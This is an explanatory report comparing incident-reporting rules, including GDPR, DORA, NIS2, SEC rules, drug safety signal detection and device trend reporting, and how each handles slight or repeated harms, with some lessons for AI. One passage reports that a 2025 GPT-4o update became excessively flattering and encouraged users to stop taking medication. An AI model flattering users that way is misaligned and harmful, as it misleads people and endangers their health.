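A risk test can require prompt reporting of grave harm to one person, which a 500-person rule would delay. But two companies with the same breach can assess the risk differently, whereas both can apply a 500-person threshold consistently.

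#### The proposal to narrow it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the threshold for notifying the authority of a data breach, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. An organisation would have to notify the authority only if the breach was likely to result in a high risk, which is already the test for telling the people concerned. It would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

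The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have broadly backed this. A June 2026 draft of their position, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the higher threshold and the longer deadline, and calls for EU-wide lists of circumstances that do and do not create a high risk. They agreed their final position in October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks with the European Parliament can start once Parliament has settled its own position. The 72-hour rule remains the law until the two agree.

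In EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor support the change, arguing that it would greatly reduce paperwork without weakening the protection of personal data. This seems right for a single breach, since people at high risk would still be warned. It is less convincing for patterns of breaches. If a marketing company leaked the names and email addresses of 2 million people, the likely result would be more spam, which is a risk but perhaps not a high one. Under the proposal, the company would still have to document the breach, but the authority might never learn of it unless it asked for the record. HIPAA's yearly return is a better model here, because the regulator receives the small cases without having to know which company to ask.

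#### Do companies report too much?

The case for the change depends partly on whether authorities receive too many notifications. The volume is high. *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026), by the international law firm DLA Piper, found an average of 443 notifications a day across the countries surveyed in the year to January 2026, up 22% from 363. That is more than 160,000 a year. DLA Piper said the cause of the rise was unclear.

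A high number of reports does not prove that they are useless, but some direct evidence from the UK suggests that companies were unsure of the threshold in 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and around a third of the callers decided after speaking to staff that their breach did not need reporting. The rules were still new to everyone at the time.

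There are also signs of underreporting. The previous year's survey, DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey January 2025* (2025), recorded only a small rise in notifications, from 335 a day to 363. The firm thought that companies were probably becoming warier of reporting because a notification can lead to investigations, fines and compensation claims. Careful companies may report trivial breaches while others stay silent about serious ones, and raising the threshold would help only with overreporting.

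### When the clock starts

Under all these laws, the reporting clock starts when an organisation discovers a breach, however long ago the breach happened. Under HIPAA, a breach counts as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under the EU guidelines, an organisation is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data.

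The dates can be years apart, as they were for the hotel company Marriott. Attackers broke into the reservation system of a rival group, Starwood, in July 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 without discovering the breach. On 8 September 2018 it learned that a security tool had flagged a suspicious database query. Investigators later found encrypted files that the attackers had deleted, and on 19 November they decrypted one and found guest data in it. Marriott notified the ICO on 22 November and told the public on 30 November.

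Marriott took about three days to notify the regulator if awareness began with the decrypted file, or 75 days if it began with the alert. Either way, the breach was still reportable more than four years after the break-in because no time limit had expired. A duty covering only leaks found within a year would have missed it. HIPAA's "reasonable diligence" wording also puts some pressure on companies to look for breaches, unlike a clock that starts only with actual knowledge.

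The number of people affected by the Marriott breach was harder to establish than its date. Marriott first announced that the breach might involve up to 500 million guests, then reduced the upper limit to 383 million records, and the ICO used a figure of 339 million. These are records, and a frequent guest could have several, so nobody could give an exact number of people. When the threshold is 500 people, this uncertainty hardly matters for a breach of that size, but it could determine whether a smaller breach meets the threshold, since 700 records might belong to 450 people.

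Marriott also had to notify guests before anyone knew what the thieves would do with the data, which included more than 5 million unencrypted passport numbers. A fraudster can use a passport number for years, so a rule that required proof of harm would have warned guests after they had missed an earlier chance to replace their passports. The penalty dealt less well with delay, because it covered only about four months of a four-year intrusion. In 2020 the ICO fined Marriott 18.4 million pounds for its failures since May 2018, when the GDPR took effect.

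### Adding up repeated events under DORA

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms to report "major" incidents involving their IT. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major" and contains one of the most explicit aggregation rules in EU law.

A single incident is major if it passes two tests. First, it must affect critical services, for example IT that supports an important function of the firm or a financial service that needs a licence. Secondly, either an intruder must have gained access that may lead to loss of data, or the incident must cross at least two of these six thresholds:

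- Clients and transactions: more than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of an average day's transactions. There are further tests for other financial firms and for especially important clients.
- Reputation: for example, media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients.
- Duration: more than 24 hours in total, or more than 2 hours of downtime in IT that supports critical functions.
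- Geography: an impact in at least two member states.
- Data: a loss that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- Cost: more than 100,000 euros for the firm.

The first threshold combines a share of clients, 10%, with an absolute number, 100,000. The absolute number alone would exempt every firm with fewer than 100,000 clients, and the share alone would miss an outage that hit 400,000 of a bank's 5 million clients. The 100,000 figure is the lower of the two when a service has more than a million clients.

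DORA counts every client who could not use the service or was harmed in some other way equally, so a person who couldn't pay for a coffee counts as much as a person who missed the deadline to buy a house. The cost of an incident includes the firm's staff time, legal fees, lost revenue and compensation to customers, but not the customers' own losses. If the billing system that overcharges 2 million people by 4 euros each belonged to a payment company, the number of affected clients would be twenty times the threshold. The 8 million euros would count towards cost only if the company refunded the money or expected to. The overcharge would probably be a major incident under DORA, assuming the regulator treats billing as a critical service, even though the AI Act would not require a report.

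The Delegated Regulation also covers missing information, which AI incident rules mostly leave open. A firm that can't count the affected clients must estimate the number from comparable periods. The firm measures duration from when the incident occurred. If it can't determine that time, it uses the time of detection, or the earliest trace in its logs if it learns that the incident began before detection. The European Commission's template for AI incidents has fields for the same dates but no instructions for handling missing information.

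#### Three outages that become one major incident

Under Article 8(2), incidents that are not individually major count as one major incident if they have occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and collectively meet the test for a major incident. Firms must check for such recurrences every month.

Suppose a bank has 2 million clients who use its payment app, which is a critical service. An overloaded server causes three partial outages:

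| Outage | Downtime | Clients affected | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 30 minutes | 40,000 | €30,000 |
| 2 March | 40 minutes | 45,000 | €45,000 |
| 20 May | 35 minutes | 35,000 | €35,000 |
| Total | 105 minutes | 120,000 | €110,000 |

If the outages affected only one country and few transactions, caused no data loss, and attracted neither press coverage nor repeated complaints, none of them would cross any threshold by itself.

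At the end of March the bank checks its records and finds two outages with the same apparent cause. Together they affected 85,000 clients and cost 75,000 euros, so there is still nothing to report. At the end of May it adds the third outage, bringing the totals to 120,000 clients and 110,000 euros. These totals cross two thresholds, which is enough for the three outages to count as one major incident, even though their combined downtime is still under two hours. Under a related regulation on reporting deadlines, the bank has four hours from classifying the incident as major to send a first notification.

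If the third outage had happened on 25 July, the January outage would have been more than six months old. The other two would have totalled 80,000 clients and 80,000 euros, so the bank would have reported nothing. It would also have reported nothing if an expired security certificate had caused the third outage, because that outage would have had a different root cause from the other two.

Counting is harder when the incidents affect the same clients. Suppose the clients hit in January and May were all among the 45,000 hit in March. There would be 120,000 interruptions but only 45,000 affected clients. The Delegated Regulation refers to the number of affected clients, which suggests counting each one once. The bank would then cross only the cost threshold and would not have to report. But three interruptions for one person are arguably worse than one each for three people, and the Regulation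 has no way to reflect that. An AI system that slightly harms the same users every day would raise the same problem.

#### Why the supervisors narrowed the rule

The Commission explains in a recital that recurring incidents can indicate significant weaknesses in a firm's risk management. Counting repeated incidents is therefore mainly a way to detect those weaknesses. For example, three outages from one server are a sign that the bank does not fix its faults.

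The EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets drafted the rule and narrowed it after a public consultation in 2023, because financial firms objected to the burden of reporting. Most of that burden comes before any report, since a bank looking for recurrences has to record the apparent cause of every minor incident, estimate the clients affected and the costs, and keep these records in a form it can search every month. A large bank may have thousands of minor IT incidents a year.

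The final text limits this work. Firms look for recurrences only within a six-month window, not across their whole archives, and they check monthly rather than continuously. Recurrences count only if they share a cause, so a firm need not add up unrelated incidents. The rule exempts microenterprises and some other small firms.

A fault that knocks out the same service every seven months will never count as recurring, however long it continues. Firms also decide what the apparent root cause is. One bank might record three outages as "server overload" and count them together, while another records a traffic peak, a memory fault and a late software update and counts each separately. Because the root cause only has to be "apparent", a bank can link two incidents before it finishes a full investigation.

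### NIS2 and the SEC

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, has a similar rule for cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and some other digital companies. Under Article 4 of Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, small incidents count together as one "significant" incident if they happen at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause. The company adds up only its own direct financial loss, and the total must exceed 500,000 euros or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower.

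If a large cloud company had the same three outages as the bank, its combined loss would be 110,000 euros and the recurrence rule would not apply. This would be true even if each outage affected 10 million users, because the rule adds up losses, not users. The regulation's user thresholds apply to each incident separately. This is a serious gap for diffuse harm, since a digital service can repeatedly inconvenience millions of people while losing little money itself.

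In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. Its definition of an incident includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". The SEC's two examples are many small but continuous attacks on a company by the same attacker, and attacks by several attackers who exploit the same weakness. The occurrences can also be accidental, such as a staff mistake that exposes customer data to the public.

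The SEC originally proposed a broader rule that would have required companies to disclose small incidents, even unrelated ones, once they became material in aggregate. Companies objected that they would have to track and repeatedly add up many trivial events, and the SEC replaced the proposal with the "related" wording. It reached roughly the same compromise as the European supervisors, for much the same reason.

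An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so the SEC rule measures harm to shareholders. An overcharge of $8 million would be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue, unless it damaged the company's reputation or led to lawsuits. The company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, but the rule sets no fixed limit.

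| Rule | What links the events | Time window | What the company adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Same apparent root cause | At least two within 6 months | Clients, transactions, cost and other thresholds |
| NIS2 implementing regulation | Same apparent root cause | At least two within 6 months | Its own direct financial loss |
| SEC | A relationship, such as the same attacker or weakness | None fixed | Whatever would matter to an investor |
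| HIPAA | Nothing | Calendar year, for the return | Nothing; each small breach has its own entry |

The SEC's rule is the most flexible. It could cover a fault that recurs every seven months, which DORA's cannot. It is also the easiest to avoid, because the company decides whether events are related and whether they are material. DORA sets fixed numbers that a supervisor can check. Banks also have to link related losses under separate, even more detailed rules on operational risk.

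### How courts treat slight harm to each person

A company may have to report a leak that has harmed nobody yet, but people who want compensation usually have to show that they lost something. The US Supreme Court and the EU's Court of Justice differ on how much loss is enough.

TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) began when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from the credit agency TransUnion included an alert that Ramirez's name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell him the car. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files, and a jury awarded them more than 60 million dollars.

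In TransUnion v. Ramirez, which concerned 8,185 people whose credit files carried a misleading alert, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that most of them could not sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses such as car dealers, and the Court accepted that this was a concrete harm, similar to defamation. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's files during the period covered by the case. The Court held that a risk of future harm that never materialised was not enough for damages. It did not decide whether distress at learning of such a risk could be a harm in itself.

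The ruling cut the number of people with a claim by 77%, although TransUnion had made the same error in every file. After a data breach, people whose stolen data has not yet been misused may therefore struggle to obtain damages in federal court, though lower courts have disagreed about how to apply the ruling. It affects delayed harm most, because victims may have to wait until the harm occurs to claim damages, and by then the link to the breach is harder to prove.

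The EU case also involved an inference that a company did not share with anyone. Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, used an algorithm to estimate the political sympathies of the country's residents and concluded that one man had an affinity with a particular party. He was upset and offended when he found out, and he claimed 1,000 euros.

In its 2023 judgment, the Court of Justice ruled that people seeking compensation for a GDPR infringement must show that it caused them actual damage. The Court set no minimum level of seriousness for non-material damage, such as distress, and national courts decide how much to award. A small harm can therefore support a small award, whereas a minimum would have excluded all slight harms, however many people suffered them.

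Later in 2023 the Court considered a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority that had exposed the data of more than 6 million people. It held that a well-founded fear of future misuse can count as damage. Under this approach, at least some of the 6,332 people in the TransUnion case could have argued for compensation.

Compensation per person is usually small. In November 2024, in a case about a leak of Facebook users' data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that losing control of one's data can be damage even without misuse or any particular fear. It suggested that about 100 euros could be appropriate in that case. The leak affected about 6 million people in Germany, so if all of them claimed successfully at that rate, Facebook's parent company, Meta, would owe 600 million euros. Few people will go to court alone for 100 euros, so how much a company pays for diffuse harm depends largely on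 whether victims can sue as a group.

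## How does drug safety find harms that no single case reveals?

A doctor whose patient has a heart attack while taking a new painkiller can't be sure the drug caused it, because people also have heart attacks without the painkiller. Drug regulators therefore collect cases where someone only suspects that a drug caused harm, and compare thousands of them to find harms that no single doctor could have recognised. Some AI harms raise the same problem. Someone who becomes depressed after months of talking to a chatbot might have become depressed anyway.

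### One serious case is enough

Regulators in the EU, the US, Japan and many other countries use essentially the same list of outcomes to decide whether a suspected side effect is serious. It is serious if the patient dies, is in immediate danger of dying, has to be hospitalized or stay in hospital longer, suffers a lasting or significant disability, or has a child with a birth defect. Other medically important events also count, such as an allergic attack that doctors treat in an emergency room without admitting the patient. A single case is enough to create a duty to report.

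In drug safety, "serious" describes an event's outcome, such as hospital admission, while "severe" describes its intensity. A mild stroke that puts the patient in hospital is serious, but a severe headache that passes by the evening is not. Two doctors may disagree about how bad a headache was, but either can look up whether the hospital admitted the patient. The drawback of judging by outcome is that a drug could give 10 million people a severe headache without causing one serious case.

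FDAnews' *Management, Reporting Timelines For Adverse Reactions Spelled Out* (2012) explains that a drug company in the EU has 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days to report a non-serious one. Both periods start once the company has an identifiable patient, a person who reported the case, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Nobody has to show that the drug caused the reaction. If a patient or doctor reports a case unprompted, the company must treat it as a suspected reaction even if that person has no opinion about the cause. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, by contrast, the duty to report depends on a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one.

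The US has a 15-day deadline only for cases that are both serious and unexpected, meaning the drug's label does not already mention them. Most other cases wait for a periodic report. The EU is replacing its main medicines laws, but EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) notes that most of the new provisions apply only from December 2028, so the current deadlines should last at least until then.

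Companies also send regulators periodic safety reports. For a new drug in the EU, the default is every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. In each report, the company summarises all the cases so far, estimates how many patients have taken the drug, and assesses whether the benefits still outweigh the risks.

| Report | Default timing in the EU | What the regulator learns |
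|---|---|---|
| Serious case | 15 days | A grave event, soon enough to act on it |
| Non-serious case | 90 days | Slight events, in numbers large enough to compare drugs |
| Periodic safety report | Every 6 months at first, every 3 years later | The number of patients and the overall balance of benefit and risk |

Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in three patients and itching in 2,000. The regulator hears of each liver failure within 15 days and of each case of itching, which is not urgent, within 90 days. The periodic report then shows that 500,000 people have taken the drug, so the reported rate of itching is 0.4%. AI incident rules mostly have an equivalent of the 15-day report but nothing like the 90-day or periodic reports. The yearly report of small breaches under HIPAA is closer to the 90-day report.

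### Finding a signal among the reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the agency and national regulators must monitor it continuously to detect new risks. Patients can add to the data too. EMA's *Implementation of the pharmacovigilance legislation* describes their right under EU law to report suspected side effects directly to national authorities. Regulators therefore share responsibility for finding patterns with companies, whereas the AI incident rules leave it mostly to the company.

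Regulators look for signals. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* uses an international definition, under which a signal is information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, and that makes the link likely enough to be worth checking.

One of the simplest ways to find signals is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares the share of one drug's reports that concern a particular event with the same share for all other drugs. Suppose a database contains these reports:

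| | Liver injury | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 800 | 49,200 | 50,000 |

Liver injury accounts for 40 of the 1,000 reports on drug X (4%) and 800 of the 50,000 reports on other drugs (1.6%). The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4/1.6 = 2.5.

A ratio of 2.5 could still be chance, so analysts also calculate a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the drug made no difference. Liver injury accounts for 840 of all 51,000 reports, or about 1.65%, so drug X would have about 16.5 such reports if it were typical. It has 40. For each of the four cells in the table, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The results add up to about 35. If drug X were typical, a value above 4 would occur less than 5% of the time.

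In 2001, Stephen Evans and colleagues at the UK medicines regulator described a screen that became a standard: a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared of at least 4, and at least 3 cases. Drug X passes easily. Each condition excludes a different kind of false alarm:

- If 4 of a drug's 100 reports concern dizziness, against 2% for other drugs, the PRR is 2. But the chi-squared is only about 2, because two extra reports could easily be chance.
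- If one of a drug's 10 reports concerns an illness that makes up 0.1% of reports on other drugs, the PRR is 100 and the chi-squared is about 96. The minimum of 3 cases stops a single odd report from raising an alarm.
- In a very large database, a PRR of 1.1 can have a huge chi-squared. The minimum ratio of 2 removes it, and with it any real harm that raises the share of reports by less than that.

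A regulator that held complaints about many AI products, sorted by type, could run the same screen, because nothing in the calculation is specific to drugs.

#### Why a signal is not proof

Evans and colleagues tried the screen on 15 newly marketed drugs. It produced 481 signals, of which 70% were side effects doctors already knew about. Another 13% probably came from the illness rather than the drug, as when people on asthma medicine report trouble breathing. The remaining 17% needed further evaluation. A regulator that treated every signal as a proven harm would often have been wrong. The usual next step is to read the individual cases and then run a study comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't.

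The PRR also depends on reports unrelated to the harm in question. If a newspaper story about rashes from drug X prompts patients to send in another 1,000 reports of rashes, the 40 liver injuries fall from 4% of the drug's reports to 2%. The PRR drops to 1.25 and the signal disappears, even though the drug is as dangerous to the liver as before.

Under-reporting is a further problem. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir of 37 studies found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects never reached the reporting system. If that applied to drug X, the 40 reports would represent about 670 injuries. The PRR can still work if people under-report everything to a similar degree, but doctors tend to report more about new drugs and about side effects that have been in the news.

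The PRR doesn't measure risk either, because the database has no record of people who took the drug and were fine. If 10,000 people took drug X, 670 injuries would mean it injures 1 in 15. If 10 million people took it, the risk would be 1 in 15,000. The PRR is 2.5 in both cases. To calculate the risk, a regulator also needs to know how many people took the drug, which it can estimate from sales or prescriptions. For an AI product, the provider's usage records are often the only good source for estimating exposure.

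### What zero cases can rule out

Most trials that drug companies run before selling a drug are too small to find rare harms. By the rule of three, if a trial of n people finds no cases of some harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n.

If each person has a risk p of a harm, the chance that none of n people suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases. For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

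A trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failures can't exclude a risk of 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, there could be 1,000 liver failures. Similarly, an AI developer that finds no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations can't exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would give 100,000 dangerous answers a day. The true rate could be even higher if the test conversations don't resemble real ones.

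The rule also covers only the test period. Three thousand patients who were healthy after six months provide no direct evidence about their health in the fifth year.

### Rofecoxib, or how a common illness hides a side effect

Merck began selling the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in the US in May 1999. Its main advantage over older drugs was that it was easier on the stomach.

In the VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller, for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib group had fewer ulcers and stomach bleeds, but it had 20 heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group. The article that reported the trial in November 2000 listed only 17 of the 20, and the journal's editors criticised the omission five years later. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo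 group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or rofecoxib had caused them.

A later trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. Merck ran it with 2,586 patients to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events affected 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients per year. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its launch.

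By then US pharmacies had filled more than 100 million prescriptions. David Graham, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. The estimate is rough because they applied a risk ratio from studies to national prescription numbers.

Case reports were a poor way to find this harm. APPROVe implies about 0.7 extra events per 100 patients per year, so a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would have seen one extra event roughly every three years. That event would also have had other plausible causes, such as the patient's age, weight or smoking, and a doctor who doesn't suspect the drug has no reason to report the event. Far fewer cases were enough to reveal the harm from thalidomide, which caused severe limb defects in babies around 1960, because such defects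 are otherwise extremely rare.

The evidence for the harm may nonetheless have been available much earlier, and most of the delay seems to have come from not pooling the trials. In 2004, Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the results of randomised trials in the order they became available. By the end of 2000, the trials included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk of heart attack on rofecoxib was about 2.3 times the risk in the comparison groups. Almost half of those heart attacks came from VIGOR, but Jüni and colleagues found little sign that the result depended on which drug, or placebo, rofecoxib was compared with.

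The rofecoxib case also shows that evidence of a delay in harm can be mistaken. The original APPROVe article reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months. If that were right, short trials would have missed the risk and short-term users would not have faced it. In 2006 the journal published a correction withdrawing the claim because of an error in the statistical analysis.

Psychological harm from chatbots is probably more like rofecoxib than thalidomide, because depression and anxiety are common and have many causes. AI companies have an advantage over Merck because they often release a new feature to a random sample of users first. They could compare those users with everyone else at little cost, provided they track the right outcomes for long enough.

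### Trend reporting for medical devices

EU law on medical devices goes further than drug law in that a rise in minor incidents can be reportable. Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. This duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk, and has led or may lead to risks that are unacceptable given the device's benefits.

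The manufacturer compares the number of incidents with the number it predicted in its technical documentation. It also has to decide in advance how it will test for an increase and over what period.

Suppose a company sells an adhesive patch to 10,000 people every three months and expects 50 of them to get a rash, but in one quarter 80 do. Counts like this typically vary by about the square root of the expected number, here about 7. The 30 extra rashes are more than four times that variation, so the increase is statistically significant, while an increase to 58 would not be. (Factories use a similar method, known as control limits, to monitor a continuing process.) The company must then judge whether the extra rashes make the patch's risks unacceptable. If the patch delivers a vital heart medicine, they may not, and the company would then have nothing to report.

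MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft by the group of national device regulators that advises the European Commission, says manufacturers should look for trends in worldwide data, even though they report only to authorities in countries where the events happened. They can group devices that suffer from the same type of event. They do not need to know the cause before they report, and may correct it later. Its examples include eye irritation that worsens into scratches on the cornea, and a laboratory machine that dispenses too little of a chemical and so gives wrong cholesterol results. One wrong cholesterol result leads to mildly inappropriate treatment, but frequent ones may make the test more harmful than useful.

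The draft is not binding, and European Commission's *Guidance*, a list of endorsed documents with entries up to November 2025, does not include it.

Article 88 applies when a device manufacturer sees a significant departure from its own prediction. It does not require a shared cause or a fixed threshold, as DORA's recurrence rule does for banks, so it is better at finding faults that nobody yet understands.

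Trend reporting under Article 88 has three weaknesses. First, the manufacturer makes the prediction, so a company that expects 500 rashes per 10,000 patches can have that rate every quarter without reporting anything. Second, a harm that occurs at a constant rate from the start never produces a trend. Third, Article 88 sets no deadline in days, and MDCG wants manufacturers to report only after a preliminary analysis of the possible cause and whether the risk is unacceptable, which could take a long time.

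Article 88 already covers some AI, because software can be a medical device. If a hospital uses AI to look for strokes in brain scans and the false alarm rate rises well above the manufacturer's prediction, the manufacturer may have to file a trend report even if no patient was seriously harmed. Article 73 of the AI Act would not require one, because for medical devices it covers only infringements of fundamental rights.

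Other parts of the device rules may become looser. In December 2025 the Commission proposed giving manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report less critical serious incidents and requiring periodic safety reports less often, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). With fewer periodic reports, somebody would have to compare the number of incidents with the number of patients less often.

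### Testing reports as they arrive

The PRR and trend reporting both compare totals. Neither is designed to detect as early as possible that a system harms one group more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for this in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. The test uses reports from individuals and updates after each one.

Suppose loan applicants who feel a bank treated them unfairly can report it to a public database, along with their age, sex and race. The organisation running the database must also know the make-up of all applicants, for example that 10% are women over 60. If women over 60 send in 30% of the reports, the bank's system may be treating them worse.

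For each group G, Dai and colleagues test a null hypothesis, the claim that the test assumes until the evidence against it is strong enough:

μ(G) < β × μ₀(G)

Here μ₀(G) is the group's share of the system's users, μ(G) is its share of the people who report, and β is a number the organisation chooses. With β = 1.5, the null hypothesis for women over 60 is that they account for less than 15% of reports in the long run. The test flags the group once the reports are strong evidence against that hypothesis.

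The difficulty is that the organisation checks after every report. Somebody who tosses a fair coin for long enough, and stops at the most lopsided moment, can make it look biased. Dai and colleagues therefore demand a margin on top of the 15%, and the margin shrinks as a share of the total as reports accumulate. They also make it wider when there are more groups to test. In the simplest version of the test, with 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them, the formula gives these cut-offs for a group that makes up 10% of users:

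| Reports so far | Reports from the group needed to flag it | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 225 | 22.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,740 | 17.4% |

A more efficient version works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 euro and, before each report, bets some of their money that the next report will come from the group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to gain if the null hypothesis is true. With the same settings, the test flags the group if the gambler's money ever reaches 290 euros (29 groups divided by 10%). If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of this is at most 1 in 290 for each group, however often anyone checks.

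#### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues first used real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination in the US. They took the reports from VAERS, the national database of suspected vaccine side effects, and the make-up of the vaccinated population from government vaccination data. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex.

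With β = 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Both groups have a higher risk of myocarditis. The FDA didn't add a warning about it to the vaccines until the end of June, so the test might have given a useful early alert. But Dai and colleagues knew in hindsight to look for myocarditis. They suggest that case studies doctors published in early 2021 could have prompted that choice. A regulator watching thousands of illnesses at once, however, would need a stricter test and have to wait longer.

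Dai and colleagues' other data set covered about 183,000 US mortgage applicants at three large lenders in 2019. The news site The Markup had already found racial disparities in approvals in the 2019 mortgage data. Dai and colleagues divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and looked for groups with unusually many refusals among applicants whose debts were low relative to their income. No reporting system for mortgages existed, so they simulated one under three assumptions: that financially healthy applicants report their refusals most often, that everybody reports, and that applicants in the worst financial position report most often.

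With β = 1.2, the betting test needed between 403 and 638 reports on average to flag a group. Members of the flagged groups were on average 1.65 to 1.70 times as likely as a typical applicant to be refused despite healthy finances. With β = 1.8, the test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports. In one setting where struggling applicants reported most, a faster but less rigorous version stopped after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had a true risk only 5% above average.

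#### What the test assumes

The test shows only that a group is over-represented among reports by some factor β. Concluding that the system harms the group more requires an assumption about who reports harm. If the group files at most b times as many reports per real harm as the average, then its true risk is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. With b = 1.75, that lower bound falls to 1, and the test gives no evidence of greater harm. Nobody can work out b from the reports alone, so the organisation has to assume a value or study reporting behaviour separately.

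The method can also miss real harm. A group whose members rarely complain, perhaps because they don't know the database exists, may never reach the cut-off, however badly the system treats them. Small groups take longer to flag than large ones that suffer equally.

For diffuse harm, the test has a more basic limit because it can find only harm that falls unequally across groups. If a billing system overcharges all of its 2 million customers by 4 euros each, and all are equally likely to complain, every group files its normal share of reports and the test flags none of them. The PRR might catch this by comparing the billing system with other products, and a trend rule might catch it if the overcharging began after the provider had set a baseline.

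### Public reporting schemes for AI

The statistics are useful only if people send in reports and somebody acts on the results. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe a complete scheme, in which people affected by a specific AI system report their own experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action the administrator has planned. They know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Existing AI incident databases don't qualify because they mostly collect news events about many different systems.

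Two US databases show why combining reports matters. When a consumer complains to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency passes the complaint to the bank, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. Officials using the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and have found real ones. A regulator that handled AI complaints only one by one could answer every customer correctly and still miss the fault that caused all the complaints.

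The clearest AI example happened without a formal scheme. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained on social media that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think the complaints worked partly because the flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny or shocking posts. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing how partners and relatives had developed delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT, but those accounts did not lead to a comparably quick response. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the delusions were also much harder to fix than a faulty update, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, social media seems least likely to alert a company to slow harms that affect a small share of users.

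Who runs the scheme affects what it can achieve:

- An AI provider has the usage figures and can change the system, but it can also ignore or hide bad results.
- An outside body, such as a charity or a regulator, is more independent but has little data beyond the reports. Charities also run out of money. Mozilla collected evidence from volunteers about harmful YouTube recommendations, but YouTube never confirmed changing anything as a result, and a browser extension that checked Uber drivers' pay no longer exists.
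- A deployer, such as a hospital that uses AI to write up doctors' notes, doesn't own the system but can tell its staff when not to trust it and can press the provider for a fix.

People can also abuse an open reporting scheme. Dai and colleagues mention "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews, and a rival company could similarly file false reports. Drug regulators can check many cases against medical records, but the only evidence for a report that a chatbot was manipulative may be a transcript, if the user kept one.

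Schemes run by deployers look the most practical for the next few years, because hospitals and banks already collect complaints and know how many people they serve. But each deployer sees only its own reports, so someone would still have to pool them to find a fault that harms a few patients in each of many hospitals.

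## How do banks record small, linked and late operational losses?

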